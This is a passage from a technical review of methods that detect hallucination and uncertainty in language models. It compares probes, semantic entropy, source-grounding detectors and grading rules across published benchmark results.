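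| Method | Questions, Llama 2 7B | Questions, Llama 2 13B | Summaries, Mistral 7B | Summaries, Llama 2 7B | Summaries, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkLens | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ReDeEP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
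| RAUQ | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

On the questions, the methods that measure use of the source mostly scored higher than the others, by up to about 0.1. On the summaries, nearly all methods scored close to chance, and none of the 15 methods compared with INTRYGUE exceeded 0.57 for Llama 2 13B. The scores also varied between the five runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.10, so most of the differences within the summary columns mean little. Averaging can also hide a single unsupported phrase in a long summary.

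ReDeEP and the Lookback Lens do worse here than in their own papers. The Lookback Lens is a trained classifier, and Kuleshova and colleagues trained it only on the small sample they used to choose settings for the other methods.

### Detectors trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state and predicts some property of the text. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) samples several answers to each training question, labels their semantic entropy as high or low, and trains a probe to predict that label. The trained probe needs only one answer, and can also make its prediction before the model has written anything. Training requires no labels for right and wrong answers, but the probe, like semantic entropy itself, misses errors that the model makes consistently. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, these probes scored 0.70 to 0.81 on RAGTruth, not far behind ReDeEP.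 On a second dataset with accurate sources, they scored 0.52 to 0.71, against 0.74 to 0.84 for the better version of ReDeEP.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train a probe to find invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. For each token, it computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state near the end of the network, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually shifts the emphasis to that highest score, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

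Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data by searching the web for each entity, so the probe learns to predict truth rather than support from a source. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test on Wikipedia text with inserted errors, the labeller caught 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, and it reached 0.90 when training could also adjust the model slightly. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from others. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear formula with a small neural network, on the grounds that a linear probe misses more complicated patterns.

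#### RAGognizer

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained a detector to judge whether a source supports each token of an answer. To prevent models from answering from memory, they collected Wikipedia facts that postdate the models' training. About half of their 4,623 prompts contain the passage with the answer, and the rest contain only similar passages. Four models answered every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens in their answers.

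The detector is a small neural network attached to the middle layer of a language model. The two are trained together to minimise the sum of two losses, one for predicting the next token and one for detecting unsupported tokens. This changes the model's hidden states as well as the detector. With joint training, the share of Llama 2 7B's responses containing a hallucination fell from 57 to 13 percent, compared with 44 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the share fell from 5.6 to 3.6 percent.

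Ridder and colleagues also tested detectors on questions where the source contradicts what the model probably learned in training, where the two agree, and where there is no source. The table gives AUROC for whole responses.

| Method | Source contradicts memory | Source agrees with memory | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.954 | 0.981 | 0.685 |
| RAGognizer | 0.938 | 0.961 | 0.693 |
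| Entity probes | 0.851 | 0.974 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.618 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.616 |

RAGognizer is far better than semantic entropy when there is a source, and the entity probes lead when there isn't one, as we would expect from their training on truth. But MiniCheck, which only compares the answer with the source, beat every internal method in the first two columns. RAGognizer's results came from Qwen3-4B, which stood in for the models that wrote the answers. Used this way, RAGognizer processes a finished answer together with its source, so it is closer to a trained checker than to a measure of the original model's uncertainty. Its main advantage is that the same network can also run while a model writes, with almost no extra computation.

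### Features for known and unknown names

Concept uncertainty can also mean an internal signal for whether a model knows about a particular person, film or place. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of many possible directions, only a few of them active at once:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

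Each d is a direction, often called a feature, and each a is its strength, which is usually zero. The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other for all four types of entity. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

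To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the hidden state of the chat version while it processed a question. Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities when they added the unknown-entity feature, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they added the known-entity feature. On average, though, the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Obeso and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic as also finding such features and showing that they influence whether a model answers or abstains.

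The Wilson Brown experiment shows how the known-entity feature can cause an error. If it is active for a name the model has merely seen before, the model may answer without having the fact. Attention heads are part of the mechanism. Some heads normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer, and the unknown-entity feature reduces their attention to the name.

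These experiments used questions without a source. A model summarising an article about Google would presumably recognise the name whether or not the article gives the founding year. The known-entity feature would then indicate that the model can supply "1998" from memory, not that the article supports the date.

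## When is a model confident and still wrong?

Suppose two models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The first gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95. The second learned a common mistake in training and gives "Sydney" 0.95. If both spread the remaining 0.05 in the same way, the two answers have the same perplexity and entropy, and both models will repeat their answers equally often when sampled. Any score computed only from these probabilities will be the same for both answers, because the probabilities don't show which city is the capital.

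Even a well-calibrated model can be confident and wrong. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 1,000 claims, about 50 will be false, and you can't tell which from the score.

The argument doesn't rule out a detector that reads hidden states, which contain more information than output probabilities. But in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found one type of false answer whose hidden states largely overlap with those of true answers, which makes standard detectors ineffective on it. The hidden states of another type form separate clusters, so it is easy to detect. The researchers conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is true.

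The limit is less strict for faithfulness than for truth, because whether the source supports a claim depends on text already in the prompt rather than on the world. The model therefore has all the information it needs to recognise an unsupported claim. Ordinary probability scores still fail to identify such claims, because a probability of 0.95 can come from the source or from the model's memory.

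### Three kinds of confident error

The Google example can illustrate three ways for a confident answer to go wrong. Suppose the model gives each of these years a probability of 0.95:

| What happened | Year in the source | Year in the answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned a false belief in training | none | 1995 | No | No |
| The model repeated a false source | 2001 | 2001 | Yes | No |
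| The model's memory overrode the source | 2001 | 1998 | No | Yes |

A model is faithful when it repeats a false source and unfaithful whenever it overrides its source, even if its memory is right. A false belief is unfaithful only if there is a source that doesn't support it. Someone looking for unsupported claims wants warnings about 1995 and 1998, while a fact-checker wants warnings about 1995 and 2001. A score that depends only on the probability of 0.95 can't give either of them the right set of warnings.

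A model can learn false beliefs from training data that contains no false statements. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* examines misleading associations, such as the one between surnames and nationalities. A model trained on text about many Italians named Rossi may confidently call a Brazilian named Rossi Italian. The study found that such errors persist in larger models and in models trained to refuse doubtful questions, and that current detectors miss them. Sampling more answers doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them contain, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes.

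### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with no source in the prompt. They first showed a model three worked examples and collected its most likely answer and five sampled answers to each question. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six exactly matched the reference.

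They then asked the question again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students only need half marks to pass a test, and the introduction contains deliberate spelling mistakes. When the model's most likely answer was now wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones in a sample with equal numbers of both.

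Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were on the "certain" side of the threshold. Instruction tuning made this worse. About 20 percent of Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and after instruction tuning about 20 percent had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was no better than Gemma 2 9B.

These errors don't seem to be random. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27 percent of the questions that produced a confident error after at least one of the two introductions produced one after both, compared with 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

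#### Milder prompts in HACK

The spelling mistakes and the low pass mark may encourage wrong answers, so a follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more ordinary prompts, including some that annotators rated as neutral. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

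Three base models, tested with four kinds of prompt, gave wrong answers to 4 to 6 percent of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they knew, and to 7 to 14 percent of those from Natural Questions. With the realistic prompts, between 9 and 43 percent of these errors were confident, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. When certainty is measured by first-token probability, Mistral 7B's confident errors work out to about 1 percent of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 4 percent of those from Natural Questions. Some of the errors may be due to the number of worked examples rather than the wording of the prompts, because the new prompts contained one example and the knowledge test contained three.

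The team also checked whether the models really had the knowledge. They calculated the average internal state for right answers, F, and for wrong answers, H, at selected attention heads, and then added the difference while the model answered:

new state = old state + α · (F − H)

This adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on questions the models could answer, but only 5 to 7 percent on questions they had failed all six times. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained.

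#### How well mitigation works

Simhi and colleagues define a CM-Score (certainty misalignment) as the share of confident errors, on questions the model knows the answer to, that a method mitigates, usually by getting the model to decline to answer. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer scored lowest. Methods based on certainty came next, although they did well on errors in general, and probes trained on hidden states scored highest. Raising the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65 percent improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percent.

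The certainty methods score low partly because the test selects errors for their high certainty. Comparing prompts with probes is more informative because neither uses the scores by which the errors were selected. Different models also made mistakes on largely different questions, even when both could answer correctly, so a second model might catch many of these errors.

#### Newer models

Newer models make similar mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions that depend on two facts and tested each fact separately. When the models knew both facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 2.6 percent of the questions wrong, DeepSeek V3.2 6.0 percent and GPT-5.2 6.3 percent. When the models knew only one, their error rates were between 27 and 37 percent. They usually stated lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but in many settings their confidence in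 wrong answers was still high.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an extreme case, a language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and had an AUROC of 0.471 for separating right answers from wrong ones. About 68 percent of its answers were both wrong and given a stated confidence of at least 80. Yet it was the best grounded of the compared models on the task it was designed for. Overconfidence about facts therefore doesn't imply that a model is unfaithful to the text it works from.

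### When the source is misleading

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tests how a false source affects a model's confidence. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible but false passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Fanar1 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered each question 15 times each with no passage, a correct passage and a misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini then compared their answers with the reference answers.

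With correct passages, the models answered most questions correctly almost every time, but with misleading ones, they answered many questions incorrectly almost every time. The team then examined questions that a model mostly got right on its own and mostly wrong with the misleading passage. On these questions, uncertainty scores became more concentrated at low values in all three models, most strongly in Gemma, although we might expect the conflict to raise them.

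Their measure of uncertainty uses the raw scores a₁ to a_K that the model gives its K most likely tokens before converting them to probabilities:

uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

In the paper's example, Qwen is asked who the president of the United States is. It answers "Joe Biden" when given no passage, but names "Oliver Trump" when given a passage saying that he won the 2024 election. Uncertainty about the first token, calculated from the five tokens the paper lists for each case, falls from 0.045 to 0.033 with the passage.

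Adding 10 to every raw score would reduce this measure of uncertainty without changing any probability, so a lower value doesn't prove that the model's probabilities became more concentrated. In this example they did, because the first token's probability rises from about 0.98 to almost 1 when we count only the listed tokens.

These answers are factually wrong but faithful to the sources. Zhou and colleagues treat them as confident errors, but their prompt, which appears in an extended version of the paper, was to use only the facts in the sources and to say "I don't know" if there wasn't enough information. A model that names Oliver Trump has followed this instruction. Low uncertainty is therefore the right result when measuring faithfulness, and a detector that flagged the answer would raise a false alarm.

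#### How the probe compared

The team also trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct. One version averages the hidden states of several tokens chosen by their uncertainty, and another uses only the final token. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
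| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Probe, tokens chosen by uncertainty | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Probe, final token only | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Log-probability works much less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, than on TriviaQA. We would expect this if a model is as confident in false answers as in true ones. The probes help most on TruthfulQA, so hidden states may contain some of the information that the probabilities lack. On average, choosing tokens by their uncertainty did no better than using the final token.

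The probe comparison used questions without added passages, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect errors caused by a false source.

### Asking the question again

Kim and colleagues divide wrong answers by what happens when someone asks the same question in other ways. They tested each question with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for choosing tokens, none of which added hints. A wrong answer to the original question then received one of three labels:

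- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the right answer under at least one of the conditions. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never gives the right answer, but admits doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer every time without admitting doubt.

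Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that change with the random seed. Many of those errors would be called semantic illusions under the new labels. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

About ten paraphrases are enough to give stable labels. Trying more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper bound on how often the model's knowledge is inaccessible. A semantic illusion is weak evidence of knowledge, though. In a typical case, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly on only 17 percent of the paraphrases and Llama 3.1 8B on 13 percent, and some of these answers could be lucky guesses. *HACK* used a stricter test of knowledge, requiring six right answers out of six.

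#### What the detectors caught

The team used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the errors twice, once with instructions that asked only for an answer and once with instructions that also invited the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the results for the seven detectors based on uncertainty.

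| Label | Share of errors, no invitation | Missed | Share of errors, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

The detectors missed expressed uncertainty least often and gave it the highest average hallucination scores, 0.61 and 0.57, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for the other labels. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because the expressed doubt already warns the reader. A detector could score well on a benchmark mainly by flagging answers that need no further warning.

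They also argue that the problem will grow as models learn to say "I don't know". Models then stop giving wrong answers when they are noticeably unsure, so the remaining errors are mostly confident, and a detector that looks for uncertainty in the output finds little. In the table, the invitation turns most confabulations into expressed uncertainty. The detectors miss an average of 50 percent of those that remain, with a standard deviation of 34 points across seven very different methods.

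The same figures can also be read more favourably, because fewer confident errors remained with the invitation, though these may be harder to detect. Out of 100 errors, the detectors missed about 34 semantic illusions and confabulations without the invitation, and about 25 with it. Nearly all of those 25 were semantic illusions, because few confabulations were left.

The detectors saw only the original question, which didn't invite the model to admit ignorance. Adding that invitation raised the share of answers labeled as expressing uncertainty from 2 to 32 percent, so nearly all the answers with this label must have expressed no doubt when the detectors scored them. Flagging these answers is useful, because a reader would otherwise see a false statement with no sign of doubt.

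The best signal depended on the type of error. Detectors based on stated confidence were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Detectors based on internal states found confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Confabulations were much harder to correct than to detect. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, while the other groups of methods corrected almost none. None of the questions came with a source, so all these results concern whether the answers were true.

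### Faithful answers that look uncertain

In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, models also gave many right answers with low certainty, even though they had answered the same questions correctly six times out of six. A stricter certainty threshold would catch more of the confident errors but also reject more of these right answers.

False alarms are a particular problem in summarisation, because one document has many faithful summaries. Suppose a model writes ten one-sentence summaries of the article about the chemical plant. Four report the injuries, three report the 2007 protests and three describe the product. If the article supports all ten, none should be flagged, but their semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than the 0.90 nats in the earlier example, where four of the ten answers named the wrong capital of Australia. Asking about each claim separately would help, since the model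 should give the same number of injured people every time.

Claim-Conditioned Probability and grouping by meaning reduce the false alarms caused by open wording, but a rare name can still look doubtful when the model copies it correctly. Suppose the source mentions an engineer with an unusual surname. Perplexity corrects for the extra tokens such a name usually takes, but the first token may have a probability of only 0.2 because the model could also have written "the engineer". Comparing that token's probability with and without the source works better. If it is 0.0001 without the source, the base-2 log-ratio is about 11, which is strong evidence that the name came from the source.

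### Is it enough to catch guesses?

Defenders of uncertainty methods reply that a signal can be useful without catching every error. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, aimed to detect only arbitrary errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) interprets their results the same way, describing the usefulness of such methods as "selective rather than universal". On this view, confident misconceptions don't count against semantic entropy, because it wasn't designed to detect them.

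The reply is reasonable when the aim is to find false statements. Even in *HACK*, 57 to 91 percent of the errors on known questions fell on the uncertain side of the threshold, and the detectors that Kim and colleagues tested caught about two-thirds of semantic illusions.

A guess detector is less useful for finding unsupported claims, because a model can also add these from memory, without guessing. How much it can help with faithfulness therefore depends on what proportion of unsupported claims are guesses. Simhi, Zhou and Kim and their colleagues all graded answers for truth, so their results don't show that proportion.

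## Does the signal hold across tasks, models and ways of grading?

The best-known results for uncertainty methods come from short factual questions, but people use language models for many other tasks. The table gives AUROCs from several settings. The models and datasets differ, so only large gaps between rows are informative.

| Setting | Result | Graded for |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions, no source | Semantic entropy 0.79 (Farquhar and colleagues) | Truth |
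| Short questions with passages | Semantic entropy 0.64 to 0.73 (Soudani and colleagues) | Truth |
| Questions about passages, RAGTruth | Mean token entropy 0.62 to 0.63 (Kuleshova and colleagues) | Support |
| Summaries, RAGTruth | Mean token entropy 0.56 to 0.64 (Kuleshova and colleagues) | Support |
| Biographies from memory | Claim-Conditioned Probability 0.65, share of samples that support the claim 0.85 (Fan and colleagues) | Truth |
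| Multi-step search | Semantic entropy 0.58, R²C 0.82 (Soudani and colleagues) | Truth |

Short factual questions suit these methods because each answer contains one fact, so sampled answers are easy to group by meaning. Adding a passage weakens the signal, since a model tends to become more confident even when the passage is irrelevant.

Unfaithfulness is harder to detect from uncertainty in summaries, because faithful summaries of the same document can differ, and a single wrong figure barely changes the average uncertainty over many tokens. On the financial summaries that Pawar and colleagues graded for whether the source supported them, even the best method was close to chance for two of the four models.

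Uncertainty should detect unfaithfulness more easily in translation than in summarisation, because the source fixes the meaning of every sentence. Sampled translations should differ mainly in wording, so a difference in meaning may indicate an error. But a model can drop the same clause from every sample and still produce fluent, probable translations, in which case uncertainty can miss the omission. It makes sense to grade translations on faithfulness rather than factual accuracy, since a translator should keep the source's mistakes.

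In long answers, comparing samples claim by claim works much better than using token probabilities, which also reflect how the model chooses which fact to mention next. In a multi-step search, a model that samples ten answers from the same bad passage can make the same error in all ten. R²C addresses this by rerunning parts of the search.

Results outside English are mixed. Claim-Conditioned Probability reached 0.77 on the four European languages of MUCH but only 0.56 on GPT-4's Arabic biographies. Many methods also depend on an entailment model or word statistics, and if these are poor in some language, the method can fail even when the language model's own probabilities are informative.

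### Images with retrieved passages

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) extends the comparison with and without a source to questions about images. For example, a model is given a photograph, some passages and the question "Where is this bird commonly found?", and answers "Canary Islands". The paper's method, LeMUQ, computes the probability of each answer token four times: with the full prompt, without the image, without the passages, and with the question alone. A small trained model takes these probabilities, the question, the passages and the answer as input, and predicts whether the answer is correct.

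LeMUQ had an average AUROC of 0.88 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, search system and answering model. It mostly kept its advantage over other methods when the search system or dataset changed, but results were mixed when the answering model changed. Binz and colleagues graded answers by exact match with a reference, so the 0.88 measures how well LeMUQ predicts whether an answer is correct. Xiao and Wang's captioning experiments come closer to testing faithfulness, because the researchers checked the objects and verbs in each caption against the photograph.

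### The best method depends on the model

*The Origins of Stochasticity* compares 21 methods on five models, with tasks in trivia, school mathematics and programming. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA for models that answered without reasoning first. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, and Deg measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

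| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

P(True) was the best method for Qwen3 4B but worse than guessing for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers suggest that P(True) depends on how well a model can judge its own output, which varies between model families.

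Deg and a related method, EigV, ranked highest on average over the four small models, all three tasks and seven measures of quality. On DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the study, their results depended on the task. When DeepSeek-V3 answered without reasoning first, Deg scored 0.685 on the mathematics problems, higher than for any of the small models, but only 0.573 on TriviaQA. On the programming tasks, where programs that look different may do the same thing, it scored 0.415, which is worse than guessing.

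Asking a model to reason before it answers also changes the results. On the mathematics problems, reasoning raised Deg's score from 0.46 to 0.88 for Qwen3 1.7B, and perplexity's from 0.39 to 0.64. The published scores imply that the model solved about 2 percent of the problems without reasoning and about 70 percent with it. Once a model can solve most problems, its correct solutions agree on one number while its mistakes tend to differ, which helps sampling methods tell them apart. On programming, reasoning made the methods slightly worse on average.

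### Where to read uncertainty in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a long trace before the final answer. If a trace ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, whether or not the calculation was right. The probability of the final answer can therefore be close to 1 even when the model was uncertain throughout the trace. *Don't Blink* (2026), which studies reasoning about images, separates the average entropy of the answer from that of the whole response for a similar reason.

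Other researchers look at how uncertainty changes along the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats uncertainty as a time series and finds that, in mathematics and logic, its shape strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct. *TrAC* (2026) divides a response into sections and records the log-probability and entropy in each, along with the overall trend and the average log-probability of the last tokens.

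In the mathematics traces examined in *ERR+* (2026), entropy fell sharply after early exploration when the answer was correct, and stayed higher when it was wrong. *ERR+* uses this pattern to design a training reward. Training on that reward could make entropy a weaker warning signal, because a model can learn to lower its entropy without becoming more accurate.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, combine two readings. They start with words that express doubt or certainty and find the directions in the model's hidden states that make those words more likely. Subtracting the certainty directions from the doubt directions gives four directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Their method, U-Lens, measures how closely the hidden state points towards these directions at the marker that ends the reasoning, and multiplies the result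 by the average entropy of the trace:

uncertainty = alignment with doubt at the end of the trace × mean entropy over the trace

This needs one response and no labels marking answers as right or wrong. Adding one of the directions to the hidden states made models respond hesitantly even to simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour.

U-Lens had the highest average AUROC across three recent open models and four sets of questions, at 0.711, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy alone. Braun and colleagues graded the answers for correctness, so these results don't show whether U-Lens would detect a model confidently switching from its source to its memory halfway through a trace.

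### What commercial interfaces expose

Many of these methods need more than the text of a model's answers, but a commercial interface may return only text. A user can then compare sampled answers or ask the model how confident it is. *The Origins of Stochasticity* ran DeepSeek-V3 through its maker's interface and tested it with only the seven methods that work from text.

Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives. These are enough to calculate perplexity, but entropy depends on how many alternatives are included. Entropy is no use when the interface returns only one candidate per token, as Pawar and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

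To compare an answer's token probabilities with and without the source, the user must also be able to submit the finished answer and get them under both prompts. An interface that reports probabilities only for tokens the model has just written doesn't allow this, because the model may write a different answer without the source. Methods based on attention or hidden states need access to the model itself. If a company hides the reasoning trace, its customers also can't use most of the methods in the previous section.

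### How the marking rule changes the ranking

Every AUROC depends on a rule for deciding which answers are wrong. A common rule uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The F1 score is 2 × (1/6) / (7/6) = 0.29. This is below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

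*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) graded the same methods with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions. EigenScore and eRank both use the spread of the model's hidden states.

| Method | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

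Semantic entropy moves from last to first of these four. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9 percent fall in perplexity's score, but they divide by the new score; dividing by the old one gives 31 percent. Mistral on this dataset is also an extreme case. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity's score was higher with the judge, 0.789 instead of 0.733.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight methods with seven marking rules and also found that the ranking changed with the rule. They prove that the kind of marking error matters. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, then:

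measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the methods can change only if the marking errors are related to the scores.

Santilli and colleagues recommend model judges, which agreed best with people on 450 answers. But a judge's verdicts also depend on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers as true or false, then gave seven judges different instructions. When asked whether the reference answer supported everything in the model's answer, GPT-5.4 marked 381 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. When told to distinguish missing details from contradictions, it wrongly marked only 76. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the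 change, wrongly marking 84 under the first instructions and 54 under the second. The researchers attribute many of these errors to true details that the short reference doesn't mention. When they removed these details from answers judged under the stricter instructions, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinations fell from 53 to 23 percent.

Valjakka and colleagues call the stricter standard "reference faithfulness", but the reference is an answer key the model never saw, so failing this test doesn't show whether an answer is faithful to a source in the prompt. They also classify the *Nature* study of semantic entropy as using this standard for its short answers. That seems too harsh, because the study's judge had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing and could have ignored harmless extra details.

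Testing whether a source supports an answer requires the stricter instructions. A judge that accepts any true addition would pass "1998", the correct year of Google's founding, even when the source gives the year as 2001.

### When length does the work

Marking errors can be related to uncertainty scores because both can depend on answer length. Suppose a model writes 50 answers of two tokens and 50 of ten tokens, gives every token a probability of 0.9, and gets 20 answers in each group wrong. The score 1 − P is then 0.19 for each short answer and 0.65 for each long one. Long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones, so the true AUROC is 0.5.

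Now suppose the marking rule counts every long answer as wrong because of its extra words. It marks 70 answers wrong and 30 right. Of the 70, the 50 long ones outrank every answer marked right, and the 20 short ones tie with them:

measured AUROC = (50 + 20/2) / 70 = 0.86

The score looks excellent but contains no information about errors. Perplexity is 1.11 for every answer and its result stays at 0.5, so it looks much worse than an equally useless method.

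Janiak and colleagues produced a similar effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Four repetitions raised AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing the facts in the answers.

The two teams disagree about how useful answer length is when a model grades the answers. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last. Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of several samples scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, which may explain part of the difference, because a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer.

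In reasoning models, response length can be a real signal, since a model may write more when a problem is hard. To test how much the other methods add to length, Braun and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups by length, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

| Method | Ordinary AUROC | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
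| SAR, comparing sampled answers | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR, which makes small changes to the model's weights and compares the resulting predictions, loses about half of its advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy and mean token entropy lose little, so most of their signal comes from something other than length. The lower figures measure what a method adds to a token count. A user who only wants to find errors has no reason to ignore length.

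But length is unreliable when the task changes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on a set of mathematics problems, but its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on other kinds of task. Length worked about equally well for models with special training in reasoning (average AUROC 0.872) and models without it (0.878), although the researchers had predicted a stronger effect for reasoning models.

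### Are these methods just clustering?

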